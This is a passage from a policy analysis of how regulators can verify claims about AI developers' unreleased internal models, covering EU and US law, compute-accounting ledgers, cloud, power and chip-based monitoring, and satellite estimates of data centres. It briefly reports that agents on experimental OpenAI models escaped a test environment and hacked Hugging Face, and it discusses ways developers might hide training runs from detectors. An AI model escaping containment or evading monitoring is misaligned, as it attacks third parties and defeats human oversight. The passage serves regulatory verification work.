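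Kwon and Casper nevertheless think that the Act covers most internal deployment. They start from its definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that the developer puts into service. Employees usually use a model with tools, memory and a connection to the company's code, which together make a system. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption does not cover work on the company's next commercial model.

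A developer has good arguments that the Act does not cover a model it has not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which helps the Commission with the models that matter most here. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested. If only employees in San Francisco use a model, the developer can also argue that it never put the model into service in the EU.

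The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has a similar gap. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but they have to give the Commission a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model in purely internal use, the Commission mainly receives the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The Commission would also hear about serious incidents, but it might learn nothing about the capabilities of a model that had run for a year without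 one.

### The first information requests

The Commission began using its powers within a month, when it sent AI developers requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this to Euractiv without naming the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

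The companies probably had to answer. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding and Article 91 as a power to require documents. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the AI Office sends a "simple" request about certain other AI systems, a company may ignore it but can be fined for a misleading reply.

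None of these accounts mentions a question about unreleased models. The Commission could ask a developer to list every model it has trained above 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not it released them. The developer might refuse, arguing that the Act gives the Commission no authority over models that are not on the market. The Commission could reply that it needs the list to check whether the developer missed a notification. It would be better for the Commission to have this dispute early, because if it waits for a suspicious incident, it will be arguing about jurisdiction when it needs the records.

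### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its code with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps.

One problem is that the laws' scope is unclear. In Europe, it is uncertain what counts as "putting into service". In California and New York, a developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". A company could have 50 researchers use a model all day for six months and maintain that it was still experimenting.

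Another gap arises because models are assessed at fixed moments but keep changing. Both states let developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A long series of small changes could therefore make a model far more capable without triggering a new disclosure. The Code of Practice requires a new assessment when a developer has reason to believe that its earlier safety justification no longer holds, but again the developer makes that judgment.

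The remaining gap, which Kwon and Casper call information asymmetry, is the most serious one for verification. To establish that the law applies to a model, a regulator needs to know the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, but it often cannot compel that information until it has established that the law applies. The Senate bill, for example, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, which is more than any American law now allows. But the department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would also have no effect on a company that kept its model in-house.

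Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without endorsing any. Legislators could base duties on what a model does, such as work the company depends on, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling the work research. This would still rely on the developer to describe the work truthfully. Legislators could instead apply duties once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models that do a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs only occasionally. Kwon and Casper also suggest requiring developers to provide the evaluation data behind each summary, making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent internal models, and blocking a company's public releases until its internal use complies with the law.

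The evaluation data would probably help a regulator most, because a developer's summary can be accurate and still omit the test that worried its staff. With the data, an inspector could at least see which tests the developer ran and whether the summary reflects them.

### What developers should report

Charnock and colleagues describe the contents of a report in more detail, proposing questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and the rules that govern its use. Some answers could reveal a good deal about a model that outsiders cannot test. Developers would state, for example, how an internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on benchmarks for AI research, what share of the company's internal computing goes to it, and whether it usually works unsupervised for minutes, hours or days.

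Because developers would find the whole list burdensome, the paper prioritises four questions. Developers should explain which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the second question deals directly with capability, and its suggested wording begins with "Broadly", whereas an inspector would need a more specific answer to check.

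Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies how many internal deployments they have at any one time, but gave this question a lower priority. It should be a high priority for a regulator that has to test a completeness claim. Answering it should take little extra work, since Charnock and colleagues expect that companies will have to inventory their internal models anyway before they can report on them.

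Under one proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. One definition of a significant change, borrowed from other researchers, is anything that invalidates the developer's published safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe to use. A developer whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report. The public would see a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details through secure channels.

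The paper acknowledges that such reports are hard to verify without access to the models. It also argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can count against them if their claims later prove false. This seems plausible for a model that will be on sale within months, when outsiders can compare it with the report. If a company never releases the model, outsiders may never be able to make that comparison.

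### Reaching the same records through general law

A regulator can sometimes demand information from an AI developer under laws that were not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce it. It can also order companies to file special reports about their business without accusing them of anything. These powers apply regardless of how much compute a model took to train or whether customers can use it.

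In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. To win a deception case, the FTC would need to show that a company was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A false assurance to customers about safety fits that test better than an understatement in a confidential report to a regulator. But investigators can demand internal evaluation records before the agency decides whether to bring a case.

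In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that Bonta also accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public. He sued under general laws that would apply to any business, although SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months.

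*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of deception in its promises about safety and security. The office alleges that the company told the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide whether a developer told the truth about models the public could not use.

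Bonta had already tried to get the evidence without suing, opening an investigation in September and serving a subpoena later that month. The complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes from the news site CyberScoop, describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. It also accuses OpenAI of not answering detailed questions about at least 80 incidents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, disputes this, saying that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

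No court has tested the allegations. But if the complaint is right about the subpoena, a formal power to compel documents yielded very little in almost two months. The lawsuit may yield more, because each side can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, with a judge to settle disputes. But it will be slow, and the models may be obsolete before anyone outside the company sees the records.

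Securities law protects investors against false statements, so it is better suited to overstated capabilities. In the United States it bans materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies, if the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping start-up called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing so by hand. A founder who invented results for an unreleased model could face the same charge. General optimism about a future model carries much less legal risk. So does silence about a strong model, because companies have no general duty to tell investors everything they know.

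A developer may also describe the same model to both investors and safety regulators. If it tells investors that the model does the work of a hundred researchers, but tells the Office of Emergency Services that the model adds no notable risk, an investigator who obtains both documents can start by checking whether they are consistent.

### How much power a regulator needs

Legislators had reasons for keeping the American mandates light. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a rule written in 2025 may not suit the models of 2028. Access also creates risks. Kwon and Casper point out that confidential information could leak to competitors through a security breach or a public records law. If an agency held copies of the weights, a thief would have another place to steal them from.

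Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may examine their own practices less closely if they have to disclose whatever they find. A regulator could then have excellent access to evaluation records that contain nothing important. This is a serious argument against making every internal finding public. It is weaker against confidential reports, and weaker still if the law requires developers to run certain tests.

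A regulator may also leave strong powers unused. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the Commission used those powers for years.

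For the stronger approach, Kwon and Casper point to industries where officials already see hazardous work before anything reaches the public. US nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, whereas nobody has comparable standards for an AI research model. Still, these industries show that governments can examine valuable secrets without publishing them.

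Most objections to strong mandates are to constant, detailed reporting. A regulator could ask for much less and still be able to check what developers report. Developers might file a short list of their internal models every quarter, with the main capability claims for each, and the regulator would demand the full records for one model chosen at random. If a company listed 12 models, a false entry that stayed on the list for two years would have about a 50% chance of being selected at some point. An honest developer would have to hand over one model's records each quarter. Random checks would never find a model that was missing from the list, so the regulator would also need records of how the company used its chips.

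## Checking a claim against compute and training-run reports

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so even a model the developer leaves off a list will show up in records of computing use. People outside the research team hold these records, for example at the cloud provider, the electricity company and in the developer's finance department. A regulator can add up the computing a developer did, subtract what its declared runs used, and ask the developer to explain the rest.

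The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons for using compute as evidence. Frontier training needs a lot of compute, usually in large data centres that are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips are also physical objects that an inspector can count, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few suppliers to ask.

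Compute and training-run reports are indirect evidence of a developer's capabilities. A regulator can use them to set an upper limit on the size of a training run, since a company that used 10²⁵ FLOP in total last year cannot have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator still can't determine from them what the company trained below that limit, or how good the result is.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

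One estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are, roughly, the model's weights. For each token of training text, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network, calculating at each layer how the error depends on the layer's weights and on its inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so together they add four operations, for a total of six. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, so for those models an inspector should count only the active parameters.

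The other estimate uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Utilisation is often the least reliable number. In one example, the Commission knew from a model's public description that training took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but had to assume a utilisation of 50%. That gave 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas 30% utilisation would have given 3.9 × 10²³.

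Researchers usually know how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, while infrastructure staff know how many chips were used and for how long. To misstate the size of a run, a developer would have to falsify both sets of records and make them agree. An inspector with access to Microsoft and OpenAI could use these records to test Suleyman's claim that Microsoft used a quarter of the compute behind OpenAI's base model. The inspector would first have to settle whether each company's total includes failed runs and experiments.

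### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer declares one training run, for a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 3 × 10¹³ tokens of training text. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The first formula gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer's infrastructure records show 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds:

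50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The declared run accounts for about 35% of this and would have occupied the cluster for only 21 of the 60 days. The remaining 65%, about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is enough for another run nearly twice as large.

Estimation error can't explain a gap of that size. If the declared figure were 30% too low and the hardware figure 30% too high, more than a third of the computing would still be unexplained. Utilisation would have to be 14% instead of 40% to close the gap, which an inspector could check from the chips' activity counters.

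There are several innocent explanations, and each should have left its own documents. After asking for them, the inspector might end up with a ledger like this:

| Use of the chips | FLOP (× 10²⁵) | Documents that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared pretraining run | 3.6 | Configuration files, data inventory, checkpoints |
| A run that failed | 0.9 | Job logs, last checkpoint, engineers' messages from the time |
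| Small experiments | 1.5 | Job logs, with configurations and results for a random sample |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 | Counts of attempts generated, reward records, checkpoints before and after |
| Serving users | 1.8 | Counts of tokens served, customer bills, network traffic |
| Unexplained | 1.3 | None so far |

The inspector can check some of these entries with arithmetic. Serving a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the developer served the declared model, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 45 trillion tokens, and customer bills and usage logs should add up to roughly that total. If employees were the only users, there would be no customer bills, and the inspector would have to rely on the company's own logs.

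A run that the developer calls a failure may still have produced a capable model. Training might have become unstable only in the last week, or the result might have disappointed managers. The inspector should ask to test the last good checkpoint. The inspector should also check whether each small job reported as an experiment started from the weights that the previous one saved, because a long series of such jobs could be one large run.

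The compute used in reinforcement learning is easy to undercount. The model may write many attempts at a problem, of which the developer uses only a few. If the developer enters only the tokens it trained on into the six-operations formula, the result leaves out the compute used to generate the discarded attempts. The European Commission addresses the same problem in synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

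The Commission also lets developers leave out of the official total evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers. A declaration can therefore follow the rules exactly and still cover less than half of the computing the chips did. A regulator that wants to reconcile the declaration with the chips' actual use needs a record of all computing, including the parts that don't count towards a legal threshold.

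Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose something similar in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Developers would describe each activity's purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption in a report that others could audit. Casper et al. acknowledge that some entries will be grey areas, such as basic research that later helps several models.

In the example, 12% of the computing is unexplained. That is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk. On a cluster ten times larger, the same 12% would exceed the American threshold. A regulator should therefore set its tolerance in FLOP rather than as a percentage. Even then, uncertainty in the estimates could hide a large training run.

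### Collecting the records

An inspector should begin with an inventory of every cluster that the developer and its affiliates own, rent or borrow. The inventory should list the type and number of chips at each site and the dates they were available. The inspector can check it against purchase invoices and leases, and by counting some of the chips in person.

The inspector next checks the job logs. Large clusters use scheduling software that records who started each job, when, and on how many chips. The inspector adds up the chip-hours for all jobs and idle time, then compares the total with the chip-hours available. The inspector should check each large job individually and a random sample of the rest, which makes it riskier for a developer to hide a major run under an ordinary name.

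The developer controls the job logs, so the regulator also needs a source that the developer doesn't control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could fill this role. Providers keep billing records of the chips and hours each customer uses, which customers would find very difficult to alter. They also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how busy each chip is.

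These records allow two kinds of estimate. The first, the theoretical compute budget, is the peak speed of the rented chips multiplied by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. It gives a rough upper limit and needs only billing data. The second, an empirical estimate, uses measurements such as chip activity, so it comes closer to the compute the customer used. Some of the operations it counts may still have contributed nothing to the model.

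Providers might also be able to tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users. Frontier training in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with a regular pattern of communication between machines and little internet traffic. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy in research data, but they caution that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers who try to disguise their work would make the task harder.

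A provider could report automatically without inspecting customers' work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. With the chips in the example above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a provider might alert the regulator at 35 million.

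Some cloud providers have conflicts of interest. Microsoft, for example, both invests in OpenAI and competes with it. A developer that runs its own data centres, as Google does, has no outside provider to contradict it. For these companies the regulator would have to use other records, such as chip purchases and electricity bills.

Electricity bills can show that a site was busy but not that it was training an AI model, since a climate simulation on the same chips can also draw a lot of power for weeks. More frequent power readings may reveal more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that relies on chips in a large training run working in step. They draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle of about one second. Serving users produces no such regular cycle. The detector tracks the training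 cycle as it speeds up or slows down, using readings taken at least twice a second by a meter outside the operator's control.

In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most successful of the eight disguises the team tried was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. It also made learning less efficient, and in small experiments the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

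These results are encouraging, but the power data were simulated rather than measured at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle also sets off the detector. The detector also cannot identify which model the chips are training. It would be most useful for checking a specific entry in the ledger, such as a developer's statement that a cluster only served customers.

A reconciliation is probably one of the cheaper checks for a regulator, because developers and cloud providers already keep most of the records for their own use. The main expense would be staff who understand both accounts and computing clusters. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, since job logs could reveal a company's research plans to anyone who obtained them. A regulator could reduce that risk by reading detailed logs on the developer's premises and taking away only the totals.

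### Rented, foreign and divided clusters

The ledger covers only the clusters in the inventory. A developer could also rent capacity abroad, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies as a way around checks based on chip location. A domestic regulator may have no authority over the foreign provider, but it can still examine the developer's payments. A hidden run as large as the ledger's unexplained entry would take about 9 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost about $18 million, which should appear in the accounts of the developer, an affiliate or a partner. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute partly because each can expose an error or fraud in the other.

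In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Heim and colleagues consider identity checks feasible for the few customers who can afford a frontier cluster. A customer might still hide behind a shell company, so providers would have to find out who ultimately owns the business. The proposed rule would not help a regulator measure what a domestic developer had done.

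A developer might also use several providers one after another, so that none sees enough computing to report. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate a customer's computing speed, in operations per second, as well as its total compute. Even a quarter of a frontier training run needs a frontier-sized cluster while it lasts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, likewise treats processing speed as an alternative to total compute for setting a threshold. The regulator would also have to combine reports from different providers, because each report might look unremarkable alone.

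Developers can also split a training run across many sites at once. Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this could keep a run below reporting thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips from manufacture onwards, registering smaller clusters, and encouraging employees to report violations.

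### Shavit's proposal for monitoring training runs

A reconciliation is done after the fact and depends on logs that a developer could have edited. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed building the record-keeping into the chips. The aim is to let governments confirm that nobody has done a large training run that breaks an agreed rule, without making developers reveal their models or data.

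Each chip in a training run holds a portion of the model's weights in its memory. Under Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software would pause at random moments, copy that portion to storage and save a short fingerprint of it. The developer would also keep a training transcript with the run's data, settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip could ask for the transcript of the run that produced it, rerun a few short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched.

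Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a run used 10% of a developer's chips, each chip chosen at random would have a 10% chance of having taken part. Some of those chips might not have saved a fingerprint since the last inspection, so the calculation has to allow for that. For a run that lasts one inspection period, Shavit's formula simplifies to:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × t)))

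Here n is the number of chips to inspect, p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of chips the run used, f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and t is the number of days between inspections. If chips save one fingerprint every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, about 95% of the chips used in the run would have at least one. For a 90% chance of catching a run that used 10% of the chips, inspectors would need to inspect 24 chips. If the run used only 1% of the chips, they would need to inspect about 240.

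Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, with ten million chips in existence, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate rises with the world's stock of chips.

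Random inspection works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips to choose from. Shavit therefore proposed tracking each chip from the factory to its owner and recording every resale. Tracking is easier because few factories make suitable chips, fewer than two dozen in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Nobody had a reliable way to recognise AI training automatically, so some chips would have to be exempt for other scientific work.

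The transcripts are a more serious weakness because researchers have forged records that passed earlier versions of the test. A developer hiding a run would also know its true history and could spend heavily on a convincing false one. Shavit left the design of a secure test as an open problem. The overhead is also uncertain. Developers would lose time to the pauses, store checkpoints that may each take up terabytes, and pay for the reruns. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

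Chipmakers have since built some of the necessary security hardware, including protected areas that could support signed logs from chips, but the full system does not exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their approach would add special-purpose monitoring hardware to data centres and build one data centre that all sides trust to run confidential checks.

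Other researchers have looked for methods that don't require new chips. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter is one, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. These recordings could provide raw evidence of what a declared cluster was doing, but the method isn't designed to find undeclared ones. Experts still disagree about how hard the chip-based approach would be, with estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

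### From compute to capability

Even with a perfect record of training compute, a regulator would be unsure how capable an unreleased model was, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Published estimates of this gain range from about 3 to 60 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reached the same level at different dates and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but described the method as quite unreliable.

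An average rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on the scale of training and that a few major design changes account for most of them. If a developer discovered the next such change and kept it secret, its compute records would look the same as before.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run t years from now needs only 1/gᵗ as much compute to match a run today. At 3 times a year, after two years:

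10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained two years later with about a ninth of that, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. If the compute fell tenfold each year, the model would need 10²⁴ FLOP. At 60-fold, it would need about 3 × 10²², a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It is hard to believe that a 60-fold rate could hold for two years at every scale, but even the lowest estimates would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated.

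Lowering the threshold every year would cover the smaller runs but also many more developers. A fixed threshold might still cover most models at the frontier, because the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold is reasonable for a regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities, but it works less well for finding every model above a particular level of danger.

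The model trained with the most compute isn't necessarily the most capable, either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, so a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have misidentified the strongest one. Rahman cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which would put OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 below the American thresholds.

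Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the connection further. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. Its developer produced it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excludes the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should have to count the stronger model's compute, but the European Commission's guidelines let developers exclude it. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and release a small one that had acquired much of its knowledge but had a modest declared compute. An inspector should ask, for every model on the list, which models generated its training data, since one of those might be undeclared.

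Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more compute for each answer. A company could give an internal model hours to work on a problem that its customers' version has to answer in seconds. The developer might record that compute under serving or experiments, so an inspector checking for new training runs could miss it.

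## Estimating a developer's capabilities from public evidence

A compute reconciliation needs records from the developer or its suppliers. An outsider can estimate some of the same quantities without anyone's cooperation, because a frontier data centre is very large and its owner has to apply for permits, buy chips and arrange a power supply. A regulator can therefore start estimating before it has any legal power over the company, though it will learn a fair amount about the hardware and much less about the models.

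### From a satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI publishes free estimates of power and computing capacity for 99 AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how its analysts make them. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, check them against free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, and buy sharper images of the important ones. A warehouse can resemble a data centre from above, so they look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

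The cooling equipment is the most useful for measurement, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and can't run for long unless something removes it. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Then they calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

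IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. The method fails badly if the analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

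Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) applies the method to a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In September 2025 an image showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. By June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW, and the gas turbines that power it could supply about 900 MW.

Epoch AI's published estimate for June, 946 MW, comes from neither count. It appears to rest on the S-1 filing that SpaceX made before offering shares to the public. The filing describes two clusters and a further expansion, which Epoch AI takes to need about 830 MW for the servers. Multiplying by 1.14, its standard allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946 MW. The images helped establish that SpaceXAI had finished the expansion by June. So the best-known outside estimate of this site depends heavily on the company's own figures. The filing is better evidence than a social media post,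 because a false statement in an S-1 can lead to a securities case, but the estimate still isn't independent of the company.

Epoch AI's figure was still 946 MW on 27 November 2026, but three days later it was 1,246 MW. The calculation below uses 946 MW because the chip counts it is based on are public.

### From megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is 676 to 1,324 MW.

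The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. The SpaceX filing implies between 2.07 and 2.28 kilowatts per chip across the clusters at Colossus 2. The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, each of which can do about as much as 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s. Analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents to compare sites with different hardware.

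To estimate a training run's compute from the number of chips at a site, an outsider also has to guess what share of the chips the run used and how efficiently it used them. The figures in this table for share, utilisation and run length (60 days) are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Power per chip | 2.28 kW | 2.15 kW | 2.07 kW |
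| Chips | 296,000 | 440,000 | 640,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 750,000 | 1.11 million | 1.62 million |
| Share of the site used | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high power estimate is about twice the low one, but the high estimate for the training run is 14 times the low one. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Most of it comes from outsiders not knowing how SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor divide Colossus 2. Even the low estimate is almost six times the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. That may be enough for a regulator to decide to visit the site.

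The range would be wider if the chips inside were unknown. In such cases, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which chips the owner had bought by the previous quarter. This inference can be wrong even when the power estimate is good. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 its analysts cut their estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising their view of the chip mix. Their power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW.

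### Permits, shipments and accounts

Data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and owners often install enough to cover the site's peak demand. Owners of the largest sites increasingly install less than that, so an analyst who relied on the permit could underestimate those sites' peak demand.

A permit also describes what a company plans or is allowed to do, which may differ from what it is doing. In March 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator approved 41 permanent generators, totalling about 1.2 GW, for the power plant that serves Colossus 2. According to the energy data firm Cleanview, none of them was in place in mid-May, but satellite images showed about 59 other turbines, many of them on trailers, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW. An analyst relying on the permit alone would have estimated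 the total capacity nearly correctly, but only by coincidence. A turbine also looks the same in these images whether or not it is running. For Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* (2026), journalists flew a thermal camera over the plant in January and filmed unpermitted turbines running.

Chip shipments give a rough total of the AI industry's computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate based on chipmakers' accounts and analysts' figures, because exact sales are often secret. The total is hard to divide among AI developers because many of them rent chips, so purchase records are weak evidence of who trained a model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

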